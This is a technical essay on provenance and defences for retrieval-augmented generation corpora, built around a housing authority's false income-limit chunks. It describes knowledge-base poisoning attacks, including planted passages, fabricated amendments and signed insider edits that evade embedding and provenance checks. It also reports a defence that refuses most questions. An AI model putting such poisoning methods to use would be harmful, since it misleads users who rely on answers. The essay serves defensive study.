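The document has three chunks, and the false limit is in the second. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a corpus that takes in new text continuously. Each stored embedding carries its own identifier; the document's identifier, source and version; the ingestion batch; the embedding-model version; and the chunk's parent. These fields are the lineage, the part of provenance that links a chunk to its origins. The design keeps the chunk's status in a separate database, which the software checks for every question.

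Applied to the housing authority, a similar division would look like this:

| How chunk 2 gets the information | Fields |
|---|---|
| Its own | Chunk identifier, position under the heading "Limits by household size", hash of the chunk's text |
| Copied from the document during ingestion | Document identifier, version, source, batch, processing steps, embedding-model version |
| Looked up for every question | Status, dates in force, access rights, permitted uses |
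| Looked up when staff investigate | Owner, approver, hashes of the whole file and its extracted text |

Chunks 1 and 3 differ from chunk 2 only in the first row.

The copied fields describe past events, so copying them is safe. Status and access rights can change at any time, and a stale copy could make a withdrawn chunk look current. If they are looked up instead, one edit to the document's record affects all three chunks at once, and a similar entry for the source can affect all 10,000 chunks in the feed. This makes it practical to revoke by lineage.

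Storing a document's status outside the search index requires a second database that has to be running and correct whenever anyone asks a question. Storing status inside the index avoids the extra lookup, but the operator then has to make sure that each change reaches the index promptly.

### Hashes, signatures and signed manifests

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

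The authority computes the hash when the file arrives and stores it in the record. To check the file later, it computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, the file has not changed since the authority made the record. A match does not show who wrote the file, and an intruder who can edit both the file and the record can replace the file and store a matching hash. Converting a spreadsheet to text changes the hash even if every figure survives, so the record has one hash for the file and another for the extracted text.

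A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. The supplier creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to its customers. It then signs the hash h of each file:

h = SHA-256(file)

s = Sign(private key, h)

Verify(public key, h, s) = true or false

If the check succeeds, someone with the supplier's private key signed exactly this file. The authority also needs a reliable way to confirm that the public key is the supplier's, such as a certificate or an exchange when the two sign the contract.

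The signature shows who vouched for the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. If a supplier's employee typed the wrong income limit before the company signed the file, the signature will still verify. It will also verify if an insider with a valid key signs false text. A failed check is more informative because it suggests that the file changed after signing, on its way to the authority or in storage.

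If a supplier signs each file separately, an attacker who can't forge a signature might still remove a file from a delivery, or resend last year's file with its genuine signature. A signed manifest prevents most of this. The supplier lists every file in the delivery with its identifier, version and hash, adds a delivery number and date, and signs the list. The authority's software then checks the signature, recomputes each hash and compares the files with the list. An altered file will have the wrong hash, an extra file won't be on the list, and a missing file will leave an entry with no match. An old delivery will have a number the authority has already seen.

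The supplier's signature does not cover the chunks, because the authority made those itself. The authority can sign a second manifest that links each chunk's hash to its document. If an intruder writes to the index and labels the planted text "statutes", the planted chunk would not appear in the manifest. This works only if the software checks the manifest and the intruder can't reach the signing key.

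None of these checks proves when somebody made a file, because a signer can type any date, but an outside timestamp can narrow it down. Gracia wrote the plan for each step of the study in advance, hashed the files and had the hashes anchored in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite. This proves that each plan existed by the time of its block. For three steps, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to rely on Gracia's own logs for the order of events in those steps. An authority that may have to show a court what its corpus contained on a given day could timestamp its manifests the same way.

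### Where records get lost

A complete provenance record helps the model only if the software passes it to the model with the retrieved text. A simple RAG system passes on only the text of the chunks. The model would then receive a sentence such as "A household of three may earn up to 41,200", with no year, source or status to show whether it was newer than a similar sentence from the 2025 edition.

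Gracia measured the effect of losing this information. Five models were given 59 pairs of passages from EU law, each with the original wording and the official correction, and had to choose the one that applied. With the passages alone, they chose the correction 53.4% of the time, barely above chance. Naming the law made no difference. In 82% to 95% of cases, the four larger models chose whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, the larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, was correct 65% of the time.

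Gracia acknowledges that the test was easy, since the label practically gave the answer away. Gracia also co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that metadata is the remedy. But the result is hard to dispute, because without the label, nothing in the wording showed which passage came later.

Records can also disappear before the text reaches the index. Publishers often put the date, the edition or a warning in a header, a watermark or a linked button, and a program that extracts only the body text will drop them. For *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay uploaded a PDF of a retracted scientific paper with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page and asked for a summary. Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all summarised it without a warning.

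Tay's tests of academic search tools found that a retraction flag can also be lost between the index and the answer. The indexes behind scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant flagged a retracted paper, but the tools' answers could still summarise it without mentioning the retraction. Undermind warned the reader when its metadata had "RETRACTED" in the paper's title, but failed to do so in an earlier test when the word was missing. Tay looked at only a couple of papers, which is too few to rank the tools.

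To avoid the loss, the software can put a short header on each chunk with the title, source, version, dates in force and status. The model doesn't need the hash or the approver's name, but both should stay in the retrieval log.

### Retracted papers as a test of the status field

Science is a good place to test a status field because much of the status information is already recorded. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, and the Retraction Watch database collects these notices and makes them freely available. Gracia took a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. OpenAlex had flagged 392 as retracted, so an AI tool that looked up each paper there would have missed only eight of the 400 retractions.

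*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such tools notice retractions. Between June and September 2025, the researchers tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five recent ones. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. They asked every question twice. A vague warning, such as calling the paper "controversial", counted as wrong.

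| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers used without warning in topic overviews (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three tools are the ones sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on fixed databases that are not updated to reflect retractions, but they could not confirm that this was the cause. The right-hand column also slightly overstates performance, because a tool that never found the paper got the same credit as one that found it and excluded it.

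MIT Technology Review had reached a similar result in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an excerpt on beSpacific, Consensus used 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Some of the companies have since taken steps to fix the problem.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, show why it matters whether a tool found the retracted paper at all. They took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both numbers). Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32, according to the paper's table. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but this isn't evidence of caution,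 because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

Models do worse without retrieval. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate the quality of 217 widely discussed papers 30 times each. Most of the papers had been retracted, and the rest had raised other reliability concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. But the researchers had not asked about retractions, so the model might have had this information and left it out.

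Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models running offline whether each of 161 retracted papers had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases, often saying that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. The comparison set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. When given the full text of these three, the models answered correctly eight times out of nine.

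Some models' answers about whether a paper has been retracted seem to reflect the author's reputation more than the paper's status. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an unusually large number of retractions, and by other people named Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labeled almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. An operator who relied on a model's memory to screen documents would remove some sound papers and keep some retracted ones.

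The systems in these retraction studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but the problem has not gone away. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). It recommended a paper that its journal had retracted in 2017 and gave no warning. A single example cannot show how common this is.

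The studies suggest that models handle a document's status fairly well when the text includes it and someone asks about it, as Thelwall and Gracia did. Tay asked only for a summary, and the models ignored a stamp across the whole page. People who use an assistant usually want an answer about income limits or soy labels and have no reason to ask about the status of documents they haven't seen. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system cannot give retracted evidence less weight if it doesn't receive the retraction status, but including the status may not be enough. It is safer for software to read the status field and keep withdrawn documents out of the model's input.

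Tay recommends excluding retracted papers by default and updating regularly from Retraction Watch. The research tool Scopus AI already seems to exclude them. Labenbacher and colleagues would allow exceptions in general-purpose assistants, because a historian of science may need a retracted paper, but the assistant should then state clearly that the paper was retracted. The operator therefore has to check a document's retraction status together with its permitted uses.

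Citation count is a poor substitute for a status field. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists it among the signals an operator can use to score how far to trust a document, but the ten most cited retracted papers in the Labenbacher study would score very high on it.

### What existing standards offer for text

A database table and signed manifests are enough for an organisation that keeps records only for itself. A shared format becomes useful when records have to pass between organisations, for example from the supplier to the authority. Four existing standards each cover part of what is needed.

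| Standard | What it describes | Useful for | What the operator must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset | Rights, intended use and restrictions | Status of each document, links to chunks |
| W3C PROV | Any item, and the steps and people behind it | Processing history and lineage | Signatures, agreed status values |
| in-toto attestations | Files identified by their hashes | Signed statements about a file | A format for document approvals |
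| C2PA | A media file or PDF | Signed history of a published file | Provenance for extracted text and chunks |

The Data and Trust Alliance, a business group, wrote its standards to work across industries. In a talk published by the Open Source Initiative as *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbit of Cisco lists their eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. She co-chairs the committee that is developing them further at OASIS, a standards body. Of the four, these standards are the closest to the record above, especially on what the operator may do with the material. But they describe datasets, so a single accurate entry could cover the supplier's whole delivery without distinguishing the document with the wrong limit from the others.

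PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing the history of data. It has three basic types: entities (things), activities (processes) and agents (people, organisations or software). An operator can use it to record that a conversion run produced chunk 2 from version 7 of a document, and that the data officer was responsible for the run. PROV is flexible enough for any text, but two organisations using it may choose different fields.

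In-toto comes from software security, where a company may need to prove which process built a program. An in-toto attestation is a signed, structured statement about one or more files, which it identifies by their hashes. The same format would suit a document approval, with the hash of version 7 and a signed statement of who checked what. The supplier and the authority would have to agree on what the statement should contain.

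C2PA attaches a signed history to a file. It is used mainly for photographs, video and audio, but it can also cover PDFs. The authority could check the history when a file arrives. But once software extracts the text, the extracted text doesn't match the hash in the signed history, so the authority needs its own records from that point on.

### Whether official rules reach retrieved documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies and many other organisations use. Its provenance control, SR-4, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance*, requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the "systems, system components, and associated data" it selects. Optional additions cover identity, tracking, checks that an item is genuine and unaltered, and the integrity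 of the supply chain.

Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* reproduces the accompanying discussion, which describes provenance as a chronology of origin, development, ownership, location and changes. The discussion also tells organisations to watch for unauthorised changes to the provenance records themselves. This is important for anyone who relies on source labels to decide what to switch off.

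This wording is still current, as SR-4 is not among the August 2025 changes listed on the page for NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The control can therefore cover retrieved documents, but only if the organisation includes its corpus in the data it names. An agency could apply SR-4 to its servers and software, leave out 100,000 chunks of text and still claim to meet the control as it had defined it.

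NIST is preparing more specific guidance on applying the catalogue to AI. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. At that time the page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, while assistants built on language models were still a proposed use case. Abaya, writing for the vendor Pellera, describes that use case as including RAG, so the eventual guidance may settle the question.

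ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is somewhat clearer. One control in its annex calls for a defined and documented process for recording the provenance of data used in the organisation's AI systems, throughout the life of both the data and the system. Retrieved documents are data that an AI system uses, so on an ordinary reading the control covers them. But it does not prescribe the fields, and an organisation may exclude a control if it justifies doing so. An authority could therefore be certified under the standard without having a status field for the supplier's documents.

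## Deciding which documents to admit, and when

A provenance record shows where a document came from, but the housing authority still has to decide whether to admit it to the corpus. It should decide before its software indexes the text, because until then no chunk can reach a tenant and no summary or cached answer can repeat a mistake. The authority can admit the document, refuse it, or quarantine it so that staff can read it but the assistant can't retrieve it.

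### Four checks on arrival

The supplier's delivery of 3 November contained four false chunks. The authority's software can check the delivery's source, signature, version and content, in that order. The first three checks are fast and give definite answers, but checking the content is slower and often inconclusive.

The authority must have authorised the source. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using only authoritative sources as far as possible. A list of approved names alone is too coarse. The Update Framework's *Security*, which describes a design for safely distributing software updates, adds that trust should expire unless someone renews it, and that a system should trust each party only for the files it is supposed to provide. The authority would therefore accept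 income limits from the supplier but refuse a file of statutes, even if the supplier had signed it.

Refusing every document from unlisted sources is practical for an authority with six sources but works badly for a service that collects from thousands. Pathak and Sharma calculate in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) that this rule keeps wrongful refusals to 1% only if at least 99% of sound sources are already listed.

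The software then verifies the supplier's signature and compares the files with the signed manifest. The NSA guidance also recommends that whoever changes a document sign the new revision. If a clerk at the authority corrects a figure, the clerk's signature shows who changed it.

The software checks the version by comparing the delivery number with the highest one it has already accepted. The Update Framework's rule is never to accept files older than those already seen. Without it, last year's income limits could be accepted again, because their signature is still genuine. The authority should also notice when an expected delivery fails to arrive, because someone could hold back a correction by repeatedly resending the current delivery. If the number suddenly jumps, say from version 7 to version 9,000, staff should phone to check before accepting the delivery, since accepting it would make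 every later genuine version look out of date. If staff want to keep an old edition, they should add it deliberately and mark it as superseded.

A document with a higher version number isn't necessarily genuine. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules, and the system repeated fabricated amendment notices in every tested case. The most effective protection in the study was a manifest of approved documents with their hashes. The study recommends enforcing the manifest before indexing, because some systems write descriptions of a document's contents during indexing, and those descriptions can reach the model even if a later filter blocks the document's chunks.

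Finally, the software looks for conflicts between the new text and the documents already in the corpus. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) shows how difficult this is. The program it describes took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them were contradicted. On a harder set of facts, the best automatic system rated a contradicted fact as more suspicious than a sound one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

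Because nearly half of the flags are false alarms, a conflict is a reason to quarantine a document and have a person read it, not to refuse it automatically. It also doesn't show which document is wrong. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in Wikipedia, so an ordinary corpus probably contains errors that a correct new document will expose. More than half of the contradictions they collected involved numbers, which is discouraging for a corpus full of income limits but suggests concentrating the checks on numbers.

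### Filters that look only at the text

If software could recognise planted text by its statistical properties, the authority would depend much less on provenance. The filter in *When Global Gating Is Enough* looks for documents that would be retrieved for too many different questions. It checks each new document against 5,571 stored test questions and quarantines it if it would rank in the top ten results for about four or more of them.

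In the main tests, the filter caught more than nine in ten of the successful planted documents, while wrongly stopping about 1% of ordinary documents and adding about 3% to processing time. But it stopped 86% of the documents that are rightly retrieved for many questions. Pathak and Sharma conclude that someone has to check where these documents came from to tell them apart from planted ones.

The supplier's false chunks would probably get through, because they concern a single subsidy. A follow-up, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), studies groups of planted documents that look unremarkable individually but together fill the results for one question. The best detector the researchers trained caught 4.2% of these groups at a setting that wrongly stopped 1% of legitimate batches.

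They also prove a limit on every filter of this kind. Let A be the range of planted batches and B the range of legitimate ones. For any filter that sees only the embeddings of the new documents and a fixed set of test questions:

share of A flagged − share of B flagged ≤ TV(A, B)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of batch look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. Ten documents about a little-known subsidy form much the same pattern whether a supplier or an attacker delivers them, so the distance is close to zero. The inequality is certain, but the claim that the distance is close to zero rests on the researchers' experiments, which cover only two corpora and five embedding models. The limit doesn't apply to provenance checks, because they use information that isn't in the text.

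Good results against a known attack can be misleading. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) report that their detector found all 24 rules planted among 60 sound ones, with no false alarms. But they had designed it around a peculiarity of those 24 rules and did not test it on other attacks.

### The insider with a valid key

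Provenance has a limit of its own. Suppose one of the supplier's employees, who has access to the signing key, deliberately lowers the income limit. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a paper about protecting government RAG systems, proves that a defence which checks only provenance gives no protection in this case:

attack success rate with provenance checks = attack success rate with no defence

An insider with the real signing key can defeat a provenance-only defence by taking any genuine document d, changing one number to produce d′, and signing d′. The defence checks only the signature, which is valid, so it admits d′. The corpus then contains exactly what it would have contained without the defence, and the attack succeeds just as often.

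The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, but an operator can change some of them. One is that a single key is enough. The Update Framework recommends requiring several signatures. An insider would then need an accomplice or a colleague who signs without checking. At the housing authority, a second signature might not have helped, because the data officer who approved the delivery never checked its figures.

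The other assumption is that nobody reads the content. Patil's remedy is to have software read it, but the most obvious way to do this fails.

### Why a changed number barely moves an embedding

Comparing the embeddings of a document's old and new versions can miss a change to an important figure. RAG systems already compute embeddings, so they could flag any large difference between versions as possible tampering. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. When Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, the similarity between the two versions was 0.9998.

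Many embedding models split a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), compute a list of numbers for each token and average the lists. Suppose the passage has n tokens, the amount takes up t of them, and B is the largest change in any one token's list. Then:

change in the embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

If a dollar amount takes up two tokens of a 200-token passage, changing it can move the embedding by at most 1% of B. This limit does not depend on the size of the change in dollars. The model processes "22" and "72" as different tokens, and the arithmetic distance between them has no direct effect.

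Patil calls this a theorem about any model that pools its tokens, but the proof only covers models that take an average and in which changing the amount leaves the lists for the surrounding words unchanged. Some models don't average, and in modern ones each token's list depends on the words around it.

The measurements are better evidence. Patil made 174 altered versions of 12 passages and tested them with two embedding models. An alarm set at an embedding distance of 0.05 caught none of them with either model. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 caught one with the first model and three with the second. With the first model, changes of less than 1% and changes of more than 100% moved the embedding by the same average distance, 0.0011.

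Other researchers have found the same weakness. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two possible answers, one mentioning a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit numbers, which are common in rents and income limits, they did no better than chance.

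In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on physical measurements. Two popular models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike in writing. The models did capture some information about quantity, ordering pairs correctly 68% of the time on average, but newer models had no clear advantage over older ones.

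For search, this insensitivity to numbers is mostly harmless and even useful. A tenant who asks about the income limit doesn't know the figure, so the right chunk should match her question whatever number it contains. It becomes a problem when an operator relies on embeddings to detect that someone has changed the number.

### Comparing the figures themselves

RAGShield extracts each value from the text and compares it with the same value elsewhere. Its software uses patterns to find amounts and percentages, then works out what each one refers to from the sentence or its neighbours. The result is a structured claim that an ordinary database can store:

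(income limit, household of three, 41,200, dollars)

Suppose the supplier's new delivery contains this claim, while the agency guidance and the authority's internal procedures both give 43,600. The software looks up the other sources for the same item and calculates the share that agree with the new value. Here the share is 0 out of 2, so the software marks the claim as suspicious and blocks the passage. If there are at least two other sources and more than 80% of them agree, it marks the claim as verified. If the share is in between, it marks the claim as disputed. If there is only one other source and it disagrees, the software also marks the claim as suspicious. If there are no other sources, the claim stays unverified.

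A genuine annual update also disagrees with every older document. Patil therefore adds a calendar of when each agency normally changes its figures, and the software flags changes at other times. It would flag a figure that changes in March for no reason, but it would not have flagged the supplier's delivery, which arrived with the new year's limits in November, when staff would expect the numbers to change.

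For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications of the IRS, the US tax agency. The software extracted 2,205 values and grouped them under 199 items. Patil then made five false versions of each of 86 items, by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000 or by subtracting about 3%. RAGShield caught all 430 false versions. A filter based on embeddings missed 351 of them.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Patil attacked only the 86 items that appeared in at least two passages, so there was always another passage to compare with. The other 113 items, 57% of the total, had no second passage. In the housing authority's corpus, the same would be true of an income limit that appears only in the supplier's feed. The defence is therefore weakest when information appears in only one passage, which is also when Park and colleagues found that models are most easily misled.

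The second passage could also be another section of the same IRS publication. This is enough to catch an insider who edits one page, but one who can edit the whole publication could change both passages. Two separate publishers are not necessarily independent either. If the authority's staff copied their internal procedures from the supplier's last delivery, both sources will contain the supplier's mistakes. Patil acknowledges that the method fails when most of the sources are wrong.

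The extraction step makes errors too. On 12 test passages with 25 real claims, the software found all 25 but also produced five extra ones, a precision of 83.3%. One of these was a total that it treated as a separate limit. Extra claims can set off false alarms, and the paper gives little idea how often that would happen. Its false-alarm test used 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so the software had nothing to misread. An operator should run the checker on several past deliveries known to be sound before letting it block anything.

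The software also misses values written in forms it can't parse. Patil tested 139 rewritten claims, and 43 went undetected because the extractor didn't find the value. These claims gave amounts in words, in abbreviated thousands or as percentages of last year's amount. Patil argues that such forms also make the model less likely to repeat the false figure. That may be true of the small, 1.1-billion-parameter model in the paper's tests, but a current model can easily read "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars". Using a language model to extract the values would probably catch many of these claims without changing the comparison step.

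### Searchable before the checks are finished

The software compares values in a few milliseconds, but a person who has to resolve a conflict may not get to it until Monday. Until then, the authority can either keep the new document out of search, which delays the information if it is sound, or make it searchable, which exposes tenants to unchecked text.

The *Bounded Provisional Visibility* design, from Xu and colleagues, is a compromise that makes a new item searchable immediately, but only provisionally, with a deadline for passing its checks. If it passes in time, it becomes trusted and stays in search. If the deadline arrives first, the software hides it. An item that passes late returns as trusted, and no item gets a second provisional period.

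An item must pass checks on both its source and its content. Xu and colleagues cite Patil's insider result as the reason for not relying on the source alone.

The timer has to run separately from the queue of items waiting for checks. Otherwise, the deadline fails when the queue is backed up. In a simulation with a heavy backlog, a timer that shared the queue left unchecked items searchable for 50 times the intended period, while a separate timer kept that period close to the intended length.

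The resulting guarantee is:

unchecked exposure ≤ deadline + enforcement delay

Enforcement delay is the time between the order to hide an item and the moment queries stop returning it. In one test with a deadline of one second, this delay was at most about 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases, so an item could stay exposed for about 1.43 seconds. The test setup stored each item's status inside the search index. Looking the status up in a separate database should be faster.

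With longer deadlines, the enforcement delay hardly matters. If the housing authority allowed ten minutes, the limit would be 600.43 seconds. If a tenant asked about the subsidy every two minutes, a false chunk could affect about five answers before it disappeared. If there were no deadline and the reviewer was away for 48 hours, it could affect 1,440 answers.

Xu and colleagues compared four policies on a collection of 600 newsgroup posts, with planted passages and a backlog of several seconds. To isolate the effect of timing, they used a verifier that always gave the right answer.

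| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals | When sound text first became searchable |
|---|---|---|
| Admit without checking | 49 | At once |
| Admit and check later, no deadline | 34 | At once |
| Admit, but hide after one second unless verified | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Check before admitting | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

The deadline prevented about four-fifths of the poisoned retrievals. When there was no backlog, it made no difference, and both policies had 3 poisoned retrievals. Under backlog, there were 3 with a deadline of 0.3 seconds and 14 with a deadline of two seconds.

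The last column of the table overstates how much the deadline helped sound documents. Under the backlog, all six sound items in each run reached their deadline before anyone had checked them, so the software hid them. Five returned before the run ended, typically after 5.3 seconds. Including the one second they were first visible, that comes to 6.3 seconds, the same as the wait when checking came first. The deadline therefore gave sound documents one early second of visibility but made them reliably available no sooner than the stricter policy would have. It also allowed seven poisoned retrievals and created a period in which the same question could get different answers from one moment to the next.

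Real verifiers also make mistakes. The researchers built a detector that looks for repetition within a passage and measures how far the passage is from its nearest neighbours in the corpus. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the kind they had tuned it on, but only 4 of 64 of an unfamiliar kind. It also refused 65 of 320 sound passages. At that rate, it would refuse about 80 of the 396 sound chunks in the supplier's delivery.

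The deadline does not protect against false approvals. When the researchers replayed the detector's decisions on 300 new items, it wrongly approved 38, and all 38 were still searchable when the test ended. The same happened when checking came first. The zero in the table therefore depends on a perfect verifier, and any admission policy needs a way to remove documents it has already approved.

### Which policy suits which source

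Xu and colleagues recommend checking first when an application cannot tolerate documents that appear and then vanish, and shortening the deadline when security matters more than freshness. Checking first is better for most of the housing authority's sources, because the text stays useful for months and a day's delay does little harm.

| Source | When new text becomes searchable | Most important check |
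|---|---|---|
| Statutes | After checking, before the law takes effect | Signature and version |
| Agency guidance | After checking | Amendments against the agency's official notice |
| Internal procedures | After a second employee approves | Content, because the likely culprit is an insider |
| Supplier's feed | After comparison with other sources | Every figure, with the programme's owner confirming those that have no second source |
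| Old support tickets | After one review of the whole archive | Personal details |
| Web pages | After checking, except for urgent notices | Which part of the site the text came from |

Provisional visibility makes sense for urgent notices. If a city's web page announces that an emergency shelter has moved, people need the new address tonight, and the notice may be useless by the time a reviewer has read it. The authority should allow provisional visibility only for sections of a site that the city's own staff control, and should have the assistant tell users that nobody has checked the notice yet.

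The authority should base the deadline for checking a notice on how long checks take on a busy day. If they usually take 20 minutes and the deadline is ten, most sound notices will be admitted, removed at the deadline and then restored. If the authority can't accept 20 minutes of unchecked answers on a subject, such as the date by which a tenant must contest an eviction, it should check notices on that subject before admitting them.

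## Using provenance when the system answers

The data officer approved a delivery with four false chunks, and any admission process will sometimes make such mistakes. When a tenant asks a question, the software can still use the provenance record to leave out chunks from unapproved sources, rank trusted sources higher, give the model each chunk's source, or keep untrusted text away from the component that writes the answer. Researchers have recently tested versions of all four methods, which differ greatly in how many good answers they lose.

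### Excluding unapproved documents

To exclude a document, the software looks up which document each retrieved chunk came from and drops the chunk if that document is not on an approved list. Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, tests this on 150 questions about UK building regulations. They cover requirements such as the minimum width of an escape stair, so a wrong answer is easy to recognise and could be dangerous. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and pass marks on 4 October 2026, before running the first attack.

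The tests used LightRAG, which retrieves chunks in the usual way but also builds a graph of the things its documents mention and the relations between them. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three tries, the answer gave the planted value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal.

With five planted passages per question, an attack aimed at the text search succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. An attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22, although Yingyan He had predicted it would do better. Both rates are far below the 97% that PoisonedRAG reached, likely in part because LightRAG passed up to 20 chunks to the model, so the planted passages appeared alongside the correct ones instead of replacing them. When only one passage was planted, the system retrieved it every time. Adding four more raised the planted share of the cited references from about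 22% to 42%, and the attack succeeded more often.

The thesis then compares three defences. The provenance filter checks each chunk's file and hash against a manifest. The graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of official values. The answer check uses a small language model to compare each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites, and withholds the answer unless the evidence supports every sentence. The thesis tested these defences only against the graph attack, not against the more successful text attack.

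| Defence | Gave the attacker's value | Refused | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Provenance filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The filter did far better than anything else, without checking whether any of the text was true. It gave chunks from listed documents a trust score of 2 and chunks it could not trace a score of −1, which pushed the planted chunks below the cutoff. It would also exclude a genuine amendment that nobody had listed, and it would admit false text from an insider whose document was on the list. The thesis includes a test with a real but unlisted amendment, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through descriptions in the graph, so the result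 is weak evidence of how much harm excluding one would do.

In a separate test with no planted documents, the filter left accuracy unchanged in one configuration and lowered it by 32 points in another. The first configuration passed only narrowly, since a loss of up to 4.64 points remained statistically plausible and the limit was five. The provenance score can't explain the 32-point loss, because every document in the test was on the manifest and got the same score. The filter also penalised chunks that one search method ranked highly and the others missed. The two configurations used different graph searches for this comparison, and the second presumably demoted a lot of sound text. An operator who adds an extra test like this to a simple list should measure the effect of each separately.

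An operator who draws on thousands of sites may have no usable list and may prefer a filter based on the text itself. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes the most suspicious group of three or more. Against PoisonedRAG's attack, this kept the average success rate between 0.8% and 8.0%, depending on the set of questions, but also removed 3% to 10% of the sound passages. The method suits attacks that plant several similar passages, but it would usually miss a single false one. It might also remove three sound passages because they all repeat the right income limit.

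### What a low attack success rate can hide

The last row of the table has the best attack success rate, 0%, and describes a system that almost nobody would want. Every answer falls into one of four groups:

correct + refused + attacker's value + wrong or incomplete in some other way = 100%

The attack success rate measures only the third group, so a system that refused every question would get the best possible score, zero. In the building-regulations thesis, all four configurations with the answer check met the numerical target for attack success, but they refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on the others.

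The answer check didn't detect the false claims either. In the main run, it never found a contradiction between an answer and the evidence, and it refused because it could not confirm the answer. The setup is partly responsible, because LightRAG's references name whole files and the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A checker that received the exact chunks might refuse much less often.

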